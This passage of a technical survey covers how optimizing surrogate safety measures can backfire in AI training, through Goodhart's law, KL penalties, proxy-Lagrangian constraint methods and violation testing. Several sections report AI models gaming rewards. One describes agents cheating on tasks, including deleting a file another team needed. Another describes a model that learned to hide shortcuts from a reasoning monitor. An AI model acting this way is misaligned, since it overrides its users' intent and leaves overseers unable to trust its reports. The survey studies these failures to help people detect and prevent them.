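| RAD | Total improvement over a reference model, ignoring any worsening | 5 if the reference costs are both 0, passes if κ ≤ 5 |
| Chance-constrained fine-tuning | Share of approved answers whose loss rises too far | No result, since it does not score the model's own answers |

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy that runs during training to meet the safety constraints, including altered copies that run only to collect human feedback.

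### Are per-answer constraints too brittle?

Pandit and colleagues defend constraining an average over answers. They argue that constraining every answer would make training depend on the single worst violation, which they call brittle.

The cost model's errors support this argument. Suppose 2.45 percent of a chatbot's answers are harmful, as in Dai and colleagues' final model, and the cost model misclassifies 14 percent of the harmful answers and 14 percent of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 answers, it would flag about 21 harmful ones and about 137 harmless ones. A strict constraint on every answer would mostly teach the chatbot to avoid harmless answers that resemble harmful ones.

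But the argument is against zero tolerance, which developers don't need in order to score each answer separately. Peng and colleagues' penalty averages positive costs, so it does not depend only on the worst answer. Pandit and colleagues also penalize each answer separately when they select among several sampled answers, and they describe this as the more conservative choice.

A chance constraint on the chatbot's own answers would be a compromise, allowing up to a fixed share of them to have a positive cost. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest a constraint of this kind as future work. With reinforcement learning it would not need a ramp, because policy-gradient methods can use a yes-or-no cost directly. But such a cost doesn't distinguish a borderline answer from a terrible one, and developers would also have to allow for false alarms. The cost model in the example would flag 14 percent of a chatbot's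 answers even if none were harmful, so the chatbot could meet a 5 percent limit only by also avoiding many harmless answers.

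## What happens when optimization exploits the gap?

Developers usually measure a cost model's accuracy on answers that existing chatbots wrote. Training then produces different answers and favors those the cost model scores well, whether or not the score is right. A surrogate can therefore be accurate on ordinary behavior and still fail on the behavior that optimization finds.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful but the scoring model rates it above every good answer, and it scores all other answers correctly. If developers pick an answer at random, it is harmful 0.1 percent of the time. If they generate ten answers and keep the one with the best score, it is harmful about 1 percent of the time. With 1,000 answers, the chance of keeping a harmful one is 63 percent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 percent. The opposite error, giving one good answer in 1,000 a terrible score, would do less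 harm because developers would keep a different answer.

A constraint causes the same kind of selection when violating the specification improves the objective. Suppose ten shortcuts lead the delivery robot through crowds, each faster than any safe route, and its people counter detects the crowd on nine of them. The constraint rules out those nine, so the optimizer picks the tenth. The counter is right about 90 percent of the shortcuts, but the robot violates the specification on every trip. Policies that use up a positive cost limit exploit a gap similarly.

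If a surrogate is provably conservative, every system it accepts meets the specification, however hard the optimizer searched. Optimization can then exploit only the gap between the written specification and what it was meant to require. The risk of exploitation is greatest when developers know a surrogate's accuracy only from samples.

### Goodhart's law

Such failures are cases of Goodhart's law, often worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed, in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down once authorities use them for control.

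*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the *regressional* form, selection favors luck as well as quality. If developers test 1,000 policies and pick the one with the fewest simulated violations, it will probably do worse on the street than in the simulator. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it only makes the result less good than it looked. In the *extremal* form, optimization moves the system into conditions where the surrogate no longer tracks the goal as it did before. For example, a robot whose people counter was trained on daytime pictures might shift its trips to the night.

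The *causal* form arises when an action changes the measure without changing the goal. For example, a robot that turns its camera to a wall counts no people, even though the people are still there. The *adversarial* form involves someone else with different goals, such as a user who searches for wording that a cost model will score as harmless.

The law comes with no conditions, so it cannot tell developers when to expect harm. Several mathematical models supply conditions.

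### A surrogate that leaves something out

*Avoiding the Midas Touch* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a world with several attributes that people value. More of each attribute is better, but each uses up a limited resource. The surrogate counts only some of the attributes, and a robot optimizes it as far as possible. The paper proves that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resource to raise one that the surrogate counts.

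In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth illustrates the model with two attributes, x and y. Their total value is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither can fall below zero. For the delivery robot, x could be speed and y the space it leaves for pedestrians. Suppose the surrogate counts only x and the robot starts at x = y = 2, with a total value of 4. It can raise x to 4 without lowering y, which increases the value to 6. Beyond that point, any gain in x reduces y by a larger amount. The robot ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with a value of 4.25. The best state within the resource limit, x = y ≈ 3.32, has a value of 6.64.

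Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition, *compactness*, under which full optimization does unlimited harm. For any level of value, the feasible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set when the attributes' lower limits are ignored. No attribute can then keep rising or falling without making the state infeasible or reducing its value below that level. If compactness holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimization eventually pushes the total value below any given level.

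Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the example satisfies it, yet the robot that starts at a value of 4 ends slightly better off, at 4.25, because the lower limit on y prevents the loss. The condition is too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a floor, and a surrogate can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

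Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. If the robot starts at x = y = 3, with a value of 6, the condition holds because no state with y = 0 has a value above 4.25. Full optimization therefore leaves the town worse off than doing nothing. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that some omitted attribute is above its minimum in the best feasible states. Under this condition, full optimization misses the best outcome but may still improve on the present.

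These conditions are easier to defend than compactness, but they also describe only the end state of full optimization. They assume that all attributes compete for the same resource. If leaving more space for pedestrians also let the robot drive faster, a surrogate that counted only speed would not reduce that space to its minimum.

The model may also explain why constraints help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot can hold every omitted attribute at its present level, a suitable surrogate rises only when the true value does. In the example, a constraint of y ≥ 2 stops the robot at a value of 6. But the robot must measure an attribute to hold it constant, and Neth points out that people often use proxies because some attributes are hard to measure.

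### Why progress can reverse

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry to explain why a policy can improve for a while and then get worse. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction.

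If the surrogate and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving from the interior of the solid toward higher surrogate reward raises both at first. Once the path reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, which may lower the true reward.

Imagine a walker on a field where the surrogate increases fastest to the east and the true reward increases fastest in the direction 60 degrees north of east. Walking east raises both. A wall then forces the walker to turn 40 degrees to the south. The surrogate keeps rising, but the true reward falls because the walker is now heading 100 degrees away from the direction in which it increases fastest.

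Karwowski and colleagues optimized surrogate rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, using randomly generated pairs of true and surrogate rewards. The true reward peaked and then fell during optimization in 19.3 percent of experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often real safety surrogates fail.

They also derive a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the surrogate and the true reward. Developers stop optimizing when the surrogate's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. For the walker, θ is 60 degrees and sin θ is 0.87. Along the wall, the surrogate rises at cos 40°, or 0.77, of its maximum rate, so the walker should stop. If the wall had forced a turn of only 20 degrees, the surrogate would rise at 0.94 of its maximum rate, and the walker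 could continue because the true reward would still be rising.

The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any possible true reward within the permitted angle θ could fall, even if the actual true reward would have kept rising. If developers underestimate θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

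### From reward models to current agents

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already observed a similar rise and fall in language models in 2022. As Karwowski and colleagues summarize it, the researchers trained reward models on a "gold standard" reward function and then optimized a language model against them. The language model's score on the gold standard first rose and then fell, but it fell less when the reward model was larger or had more training data. With the gold standard, the researchers could track the true objective throughout training, which is much harder when that objective is human judgment.

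More recent work studies *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated an earlier experiment with open models and software. Reward hacking appeared consistently during reinforcement learning in a range of models and settings. Some of the trained models also behaved very badly in unrelated tests, but this effect was inconsistent.

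Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often finished agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, added in November 2026, cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using.

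The wide range suggests that training current agents does not inevitably make them cheat often. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, but a low rate on these scenarios does not rule out cheating elsewhere.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. In October 2026 Google disclosed a training run that damaged this check by accidentally applying a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's safety work on its new model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details of the training run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

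During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Of every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it mentioned about 89 and left 11 unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26 percent as their typical features, the model took 126 at the end, of which it mentioned about 80 and left 46 unmentioned. A developer using the surrogate, a count of suspicious words, would have seen a large improvement while the model took more shortcuts and left about four times as many unmentioned.

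This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. The model earned reward for taking a shortcut and was penalized for mentioning it, so it could do best by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, which supports this explanation. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But once training optimizes a check, it no longer provides independent evidence, and developers need tests they have kept out of training.

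### What a KL penalty permits

The usual way to limit optimization pressure on a language model is to penalize its distance from a *reference model*, typically the same model before reinforcement learning. If π(y) is the new model's probability of giving answer y and π_ref(y) is the reference model's, the KL divergence is

KL(π, π_ref) = E[ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where the average is over the new model's answers. Training then maximizes E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

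Because the divergence is an average, large changes to rare answers cost little. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million, and training raises this to one in a thousand without otherwise changing the relative probabilities. The divergence is

0.001 · ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010,

or about 0.006 nats. Raising the probability to 1 percent would cost about 0.08 nats. For comparison, generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward costs up to ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats. A model can therefore become a thousand times more likely to give a harmful answer for about 0.3 percent of the divergence that this mild selection may use.

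The penalty allows such a change, but the change happens only if the reward favors the harmful answer, and a small reward error can be enough. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) gives the formula for the best policy under the penalty: multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescale. With β = 0.1, overrating a harmful answer by 0.69 points makes it about a thousand times more likely relative to the others.

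Developers could penalize the chi-squared divergence instead, which averages the squared relative change in each answer's probability over the reference model's answers. The thousandfold increase adds about 1 to this divergence, which is 14 percent of what choosing the best of 16 answers adds. But this penalty also makes it harder for the model to learn good answers that the reference model rarely gives.

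### Errors with heavy tails

How well a KL penalty works also depends on how rare very large errors in the reward are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards that equal an answer's true value plus an error. The error has a *heavy tail* if the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when the error has a heavy tail, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the KL penalty, with no more true value than the reference model. If the error has a light tail, the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value as the penalty gets weaker.

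A numerical example shows why the results differ. Suppose the error is independent of the true value and exceeds any large number R with probability 1/R². Errors above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that raises this probability to one in a thousand increases the average reward by at least 1,000 points, all of it error, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from the original policy. If the error instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, increasing its average by 1,000 would require a KL divergence of at least 500,000 nats.

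"Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that the model becomes worse than the reference. Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails, though they warn that future sources of reward may differ. A score bounded between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail. However, an error of 0.69 points in the harmful answer's score was enough to make that answer a thousand times more likely, even without a heavy tail.

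The guarantee for light tails also depends on the error being independent of the true value. Suppose the true value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The surrogate is exact for values above 1 or below −1, but for the mediocre answers in between, its error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Almost every answer with an extremely high score is a mediocre one with a large error, so the average true value of the selected answers never gets much above 1. If the same error applied independently to all answers, their average true value would keep growing with the score. So making the surrogate more accurate for the best answers makes extreme selection less useful.

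El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If the true value and the error jointly follow a normal distribution, selecting scores above a high threshold m gives an average true value of about

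m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. They assume that a is larger than b. The numerator is the covariance between the true value and the surrogate, so the formula favors selection whenever these two are positively correlated. Their correlation among the selected answers still shrinks toward zero, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call the benign form. A developer who watched only that correlation would conclude that the surrogate had stopped working.

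They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur mainly when the true value is low. Optimization then drives the true value toward its minimum, which is the strong form. The true value falls faster when the error's tail is less heavy, so how heavy the tail is does not alone determine how much harm optimization does.

### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence of a language model, because it involves every possible text. Developers estimate it from sampled answers, then often add the estimate to the loss and let software differentiate it. Tang and Munos show that this usually gives the wrong gradient. Changing the model's parameters changes both the estimate for each answer and how often the model gives that answer, but the software accounts only for the first effect.

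The table compares three common estimates, where ℓ = ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for a sampled answer y.

| Estimate | Its average | Average gradient when differentiated |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ | The KL divergence | Zero |
| ℓ + e^(−ℓ) − 1 | The KL divergence | The gradient of KL(π_ref, π), with the models swapped |
| ℓ²/2 | A different number | The gradient of the KL divergence |

A model with only two possible answers shows why the first estimate fails. Suppose the model gives the first answer with probability q. The derivative of ln q is 1/q, and the model samples this answer a share q of the time, so the answer contributes 1 to the average gradient. The second answer contributes −1, and the two cancel. The penalty therefore adds noise to training but, on average, does not limit how far the model changes.

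Swapping the models matters because KL(π_ref, π) is an average over the reference model's answers, so it gives little weight to answers that model almost never gives. Suppose the harmful answer has a reference probability of one in a million and is overrated by 0.69 points, while all other answers earn the same reward. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the intended penalty gives the harmful answer about 0.1 percent of the time. The swapped divergence is approximately −ln(1 − q), where q is the new probability of the harmful answer. Training therefore maximizes 0.69q + 0.1 · ln(1 − q), and the best policy gives the harmful answer about 86 percent of the time. An actual training run might never reach this policy, because it may never sample a one-in-a-million answer.

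*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested the first two estimates by training language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Subtracting the first estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient. With this method, training was stable and the models did better on both mathematics and unfamiliar science questions. Differentiating the first estimate instead could make training unstable, and subtracting the second from the reward caused training to collapse.

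Training was stable when it differentiated the second estimate, as the popular algorithm GRPO does, even though the gradient was wrong. A flawed penalty can therefore go unnoticed. The experiments measured the accuracy of answers, so they do not show how the choice affects harmful answers.

Two papers from 2026 support the analysis. *EMA Policy Gradient* derives the same gradient as the analysis for each of the three estimates. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* combines the value of the second estimate with the gradient of the third, but notes that even the third has a biased gradient if the sampled answers come from an older version of the model. Tang and Munos add that a correct gradient for each token is not enough, because each token also affects the divergence of the tokens that follow.

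### When limited optimization helps

Optimizing an imperfect surrogate often improves the true objective. Dai and colleagues' cost models made many mistakes, yet human labelers found far fewer harmful answers after training. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, about four in five runs showed no drop in the true reward.

The models predict such gains under certain conditions. In Karwowski and colleagues' geometric model, the true reward rises at first if training starts in the interior and the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. If values and errors are normally distributed, a positive correlation is enough.

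For surrogates that omit attributes, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require more. The surrogate must cover the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource, and the robot must not lower the other attributes needlessly. Every gain on the surrogate is then a real gain within some region around the current state. Without the second requirement, a robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the surrogate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that switching the robot off immediately is then the only way to guarantee against a loss.

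Neth suggests optimizing until things start to get worse, then stopping and looking for a better surrogate. For this to work, people must be able to tell whether the true objective is rising or falling, though they don't need to measure it exactly, and they must still be able to switch the system off.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that every surrogate is imperfect, that training never satisfies it exactly, and that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will become harmful. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization.

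Good early results do not reveal the turning point, where further optimization of the surrogate starts to reduce the true value. The suggestion that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default has less support, since the outcome depends on the tails of the surrogate's errors and on how those errors relate to the true value. Developers may still be able to notice the turning point when it comes, even if they cannot predict it.

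An increase in rare violations is much harder to notice than a drop in average quality. A few hundred ratings may be enough to show that a chatbot's answers have become less helpful overall. But if harmful answers become ten times more common, rising from one in a million to one in 100,000, they are still too rare for ordinary samples to show the change.

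## Can the original requirement steer training while a surrogate supplies the gradients?

Training with a Lagrange multiplier alternates between updating the model's parameters, which requires the constraint's gradient, and updating the multiplier, which requires only the constraint's value. A violation rate has no usable gradient, but developers can compute its value by counting violations. In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) therefore use the surrogate to update the parameters and the original constraint to update the multiplier. They call this the *proxy-Lagrangian*.

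### One step of the method

Let g₀(θ) be the loss on the main task, g(θ) the measured violation rate minus its limit, and g̃(θ) the surrogate minus the same limit. The surrogate has to be a majorizer, so g̃ is never below g. The simplest version of the method repeats two updates:

θ ← θ − η₁ · ∇[g₀(θ) + λ · g̃(θ)]

λ ← max(0, λ + η₂ · g(θ)).

Here η₁ and η₂ are step sizes. An ordinary surrogate Lagrangian has the same first line but uses g̃ in the second line too.

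Suppose the limit is 5 percent, the measured violation rate is 4 percent and the surrogate's value is 20 percent. With λ = 1 and η₂ = 10, the ordinary method raises the multiplier to 1 + 10 · 0.15 = 2.5. This pushes the model further from violations even though it already complies, and usually makes it worse at the main task. The two-part method lowers the multiplier to 1 − 10 · 0.01 = 0.9, which gives the main task more weight.

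The surrogate's shape still matters because it determines which cases get the most weight in training, but its overall level no longer does. If it were five times too high everywhere, the multiplier could settle at a fifth of its former value and the parameters would follow the same path.

The version with a proof gives the task a weight λ₁ and the constraint a weight λ₂, which sum to 1. The parameters follow the gradient of λ₁g₀ + λ₂g̃. To update the weights, the algorithm keeps a two-by-two matrix M. It multiplies each entry Mᵢⱼ by exp(η₂ · Δᵢ · λⱼ), where Δ₁ = 0 and Δ₂ = g, then rescales each column to sum to 1. The new weights are the ones that M leaves unchanged. If both weights start at 0.5, one step with the numbers above lowers the constraint's weight to 0.49. Using the surrogate's value instead of g would raise it to 0.68.

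### What the theorem guarantees

Such training can be analyzed as a game in which one player chooses the parameters and the other chooses the multiplier. With an ordinary Lagrangian, the game is zero-sum because the first player minimizes the same function that the second maximizes. The proxy-Lagrangian game is not zero-sum because the players have different functions. In the example, the constraint is 15 points over its limit in the first player's function and one point under it in the second's.

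This makes the game harder to solve. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, and no efficient method is known for finding one in general games that are not zero-sum. Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker equilibrium is enough. It requires the multiplier player to have low *swap regret*, meaning that no rule of the form "whenever you put weight on A, put it on B instead" would have done much better in hindsight. The multiplier player uses the matrix M to achieve this.

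The theorem concerns a random mixture of the models produced during training. On average over the mixture, the original constraint nearly holds, and the task loss is nearly as low as that of the best model that meets the *surrogate* constraint. So the theorem doesn't guarantee better task performance than ordinary surrogate training. Performance may still be better because the original constraint has a larger feasible set.

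The proof also assumes either that the loss and surrogate are convex or that an optimizer nearly minimizes the penalized loss in every round. Neither holds for neural networks trained in the usual way. Even with a perfect optimizer, if the task loss lies between 0 and 1 and some model meets the surrogate constraint with two percentage points to spare, the theorem guarantees a violation rate within one point of its limit only after about 130 million rounds.

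### Why one model may not be enough

Suppose the delivery robot can learn only two policies. The fast one delivers ten parcels per trip and enters a crowd on 9 percent of trips, and the careful one delivers eight and enters a crowd on 1 percent. The limit is 5 percent. Even with an exact surrogate, training favors the fast policy when λ is below 25 and the careful policy when it is above 25. λ rises under the fast policy and falls under the careful one, so training switches between them forever.

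If the robot instead picks one of the two at random before each trip, it delivers nine parcels on average and meets the limit exactly. Developers can find such a mixture by saving models during training, measuring each one's loss and violation rates, and solving a linear program for the best probabilities. Cotter and colleagues prove that with m constraints, the best mixture needs at most m + 1 models.

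A town that wants a single policy must choose between a fast one that breaks the limit and one that delivers a fifth fewer parcels. It may still prefer a single policy to a mixture. In a longer companion paper, Cotter and colleagues point out that mixtures take more memory, are harder to test and debug, and may feel less fair to the people affected by their decisions.

Converting a mixture into one deterministic model may reduce accuracy or mildly violate the constraint, as *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) acknowledges, though the randomized classifiers in that paper are already nearly deterministic. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) discusses an earlier construction that typically gives similar individuals very different predictions. The conversion is hardest when many cases look alike, since a deterministic rule can't accept only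 some of them. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) cites a lower bound on the loss that depends on how often cases have exactly the same probability of a positive label.

### The experiments of 2018

Cotter and colleagues first tested the method with linear classifiers on the census income data. Among people who actually had high incomes, the classifier had to accept each of four groups (women, men, Black people and white people) at no less than 95 percent of the overall rate. The table gives the ratio for the worst-off group. Both constrained results come from mixtures of three models.

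| Training | Test error (%) | Lowest ratio, training data (%) | Lowest ratio, test data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2 | 82.8 | 81.6 |
| Hinge surrogate in both updates | 15.5 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | 14.2 | 95.0 | 94.4 |

The ordinary surrogate went well beyond the requirement and lost accuracy as a result. The proxy-Lagrangian met the requirement exactly on the training data without losing accuracy, but it lacked the safety margin that the surrogate's extra strictness had provided, and it narrowly missed the requirement on new data.

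The companion paper compared methods on seven datasets, four of them from Google products. On training data, mixtures from the simple version of the method had a lower error than mixtures from the hinge surrogate on six datasets, and never exceeded a limit by more. On test data, their error was lower on all seven, but they did worse on the constraints on three. In one task, a classifier had to decide whether two records described the same business, while finding at least 95 percent of the true matches in each of 16 countries. The full proxy-Lagrangian had a lower test error than the hinge surrogate (19.8 percent versus 25.4 percent) but missed its worst constraint by more (9.0 points versus 2.8). Cotter and colleagues say it is inconclusive which method gives better solutions in practice.

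The paper also found little practical benefit in the matrix update. The simple version usually had slightly smaller violations and slightly larger errors, and the paper recommends either version.

### Separate data for the multiplier

A model can overfit a constraint just as it can overfit a task. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by giving the two players different datasets. One player updates the parameters using the task loss and the surrogate on training data, while the other updates the multiplier using the original constraint on separate validation data.

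A network with millions of parameters can memorize its training examples, but the validation data influence training only through the multipliers, one per constraint, so much less information about them can leak into the model. For two idealized algorithms, the paper bounds the difference between the violation rates on validation data and on new data, regardless of the model's size. Suppose there is one constraint, which limits a violation rate, so each example counts as either 0 or 1. With 10,000 validation examples, task and surrogate losses between −1 and 1, an optimization tolerance of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, the first algorithm's bound is about 2.3 percentage points. That is helpful for a limit of 20 percent but too large to be useful for a limit of one in a thousand. Reducing the bound to a tenth of a point would take about five million validation examples.

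The practical version reduced constraint violations on three of four real datasets, averaged over 100 random splits. On the reoffending data, the largest violation on test data fell from 3.8 to 0.4 points, while the error rose from 35.3 to 37.8 percent. On the income data, the violation fell from 1.1 to 0.5 points and the error rose from 15.6 to 16.9 percent. On the business-record matching task, results barely changed.

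The higher errors are unsurprising, because the parameters were trained on only half the data. A simpler remedy is to train on all the data with a slightly stricter limit, as the companion paper advises for small datasets. The experiments did not compare the two approaches, so they don't show that splitting the data is the better way to gain a margin. Validation data used to set the multiplier are also no longer independent, so a final test needs a third set.

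### Later uses in deep learning

*Cooper* (2025), a software library for constrained deep learning, includes the proxy-Lagrangian. *Balancing Act* (2023) applies constraints on measured accuracy to pruning, which removes connections to make a network smaller. The constraints are meant to keep any group from losing much more accuracy than the others. Small training batches made the accuracy measurements very noisy, especially for small groups, so the method averages over the k most recent examples from each group. A larger k reduces the noise but includes more results from earlier versions of the network.

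*Position* argues for using multipliers instead of fixed penalties. In its example, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class must be at least 70 percent. Fixed penalties either fell short of the target or overshot it, whereas a multiplier reached it over a broad range of step sizes. But the average probability is a surrogate for the share of cases assigned to that class. A classifier that gives every case a probability of 0.7 meets the target exactly, yet it assigns every case to that class.

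In reinforcement learning, policy-gradient methods can use the yes-or-no cost in both updates. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) does this by adding learned multipliers to GRPO, which rescales rewards by their spread within a group of samples. If developers add the weighted costs to the reward before rescaling, raising one multiplier also changes the influence of every other term. Rescaling each term before combining them avoids this and made the multipliers more stable.

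A single multiplier depends only on the average violation, so many small violations affect it the same way as a few large ones with the same average. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes small language models with a separate multiplier for each example.

The same approach could work for a chatbot. Safe RLHF uses its cost model to update both the parameters and the multiplier. Developers could keep the cost model for the gradients and use human verdicts to update the multiplier, since it can change much less often than the parameters. If reviewers labeled 400 answers per round and the true rate of harm was 5 percent, their estimate would typically be off by about one percentage point.

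### Simpler ways to use the original measure

*Limit adjustment* keeps ordinary surrogate training and changes only the surrogate's limit. If a limit of 20 percent on the surrogate gives a measured violation rate of 4 percent, developers can try 25 percent, then 22, until the measured rate reaches 5. With one constraint, this can find any single model that exactly minimizes the proxy-Lagrangian's penalized loss, because that model also has the lowest unpenalized loss of any model whose surrogate value is no higher than its own. But every trial takes a full training run. Half a dozen runs may be practical for one limit, but searching over separate limits for 16 countries is not.

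*Sharpening* brings the surrogate closer to the violation count as training proceeds. For a sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−β(Z − τ))), developers might start with β = 2 and finish with β = 50. For a trip one minute over the threshold, the slope is 0.21 at the start and about 10⁻²⁰ at the end. Early training can therefore correct serious violations, and late training adjusts the cases near the threshold. But any serious violation that remains once β is large gets almost no further correction. A fixed schedule also doesn't depend on the measured violation rate, so developers still have to check that rate.

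*Checkpoint selection* measures the original constraint on models saved during training and keeps the best one. On four of the seven datasets in the companion paper, the final model was strictly worse on test data than the selected one. The selected model often did as well as the mixtures, which suggests that randomization matters less in practice than in theory.

Cotter and colleagues ranked the models by loss and by largest violation, then chose the model whose worse rank was best. This rule can select a model that breaks the limit. On the business records, the model it selected from the proxy-Lagrangian run exceeded the limit by 6.8 points on training data, compared with 2.5 for the final model. For a safety requirement, it makes more sense to discard every model over the limit and then choose by loss. Even then, a model's measured violation rate can be low by chance. If 100 saved models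 all have a true violation rate of 6 percent, and developers measure each on its own sample of 500 trips, the lowest measured rate will typically be between 3 and 4 percent.

*Counterexample-guided retraining* uses a verifier to find inputs that violate the specification, adds them to the training data, and repeats. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) describes a language that supports such a loop by translating one written specification into both a training loss and queries for the verifier Marabou. In its example, a neural network steers a car in a crosswind. The specification requires the steering output, plus twice the current position reading, minus the previous reading, to lie between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 meters of the road's center.

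The network receives these readings rescaled to between 0 and 1, so Marabou might report a violation at 0.9 and 0.1. Vehicle converts these values back to readings of 3.2 meters on either side of the center, which an engineer can understand. If the verifier proves that no violation remains, the specification holds for every permitted input, however crude the training loss was. But correcting one input can create a violation elsewhere, so the loop may never finish. Daggitt and colleagues describe guaranteed training as an open problem.

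### When the measurement fails

All of these methods need a way to evaluate the original requirement. If developers use the cost model's outputs to calculate the "measured" violation rate, the multiplier will enforce a limit on those outputs, including the wrong ones. Measuring the specification also doesn't close the writing gap, since the robot that blocks a square's only exit still has a violation rate of zero. Verifiers need a requirement written as a formula, and Daggitt and colleagues note that their method does not easily apply to language or vision.

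The surrogate's gradients must also reduce violations of the original requirement. Suppose the surrogate penalizes noise, but the robot's remaining violations all occur at silent vigils. Because the measured violation rate stays above the limit, the multiplier keeps rising, but this only makes the robot more reluctant to enter noisy streets. Developers can at least detect this failure, since the violation rate stays the same as the multiplier grows.

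Rare violations are a harder problem. Suppose the limit is one trip in 100,000 and the robot enters crowds twice that often. A batch of 1,000 trips contains no violation 98 percent of the time, and every such batch lowers the multiplier slightly. A batch with one violation raises it by 99 times as much. The multiplier rises on average, as it should, but the trend takes about 800,000 trips to stand out clearly from the noise, and the policy changes in the meantime. Human review has the same problem at much higher violation rates. If two answers in a thousand are harmful and the limit is one in a thousand, a panel reading 400 answers will find no harmful ones almost half the time.

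A verifier can find a rare violation without waiting for it to occur, if the network is small enough to check. If it isn't, a conservative surrogate may be better than the original constraint for updating the multiplier. For example, a limit on how often the robot comes within ten meters of a crowd is stricter than the town requires, but near misses are common enough to change the multiplier in almost every batch.

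## How can a trained system be tested against the original requirement?

Once training ends, developers no longer need a gradient, so they can run the system and count how often it violates the original specification. But the count covers only the runs they sampled, and the violations that matter most are often rare or hard to judge.

### Counting violations

If a robot's violation rate per trip is p, it completes n independent trips without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n clean trips, developers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n, because a robot with a higher rate would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trips.

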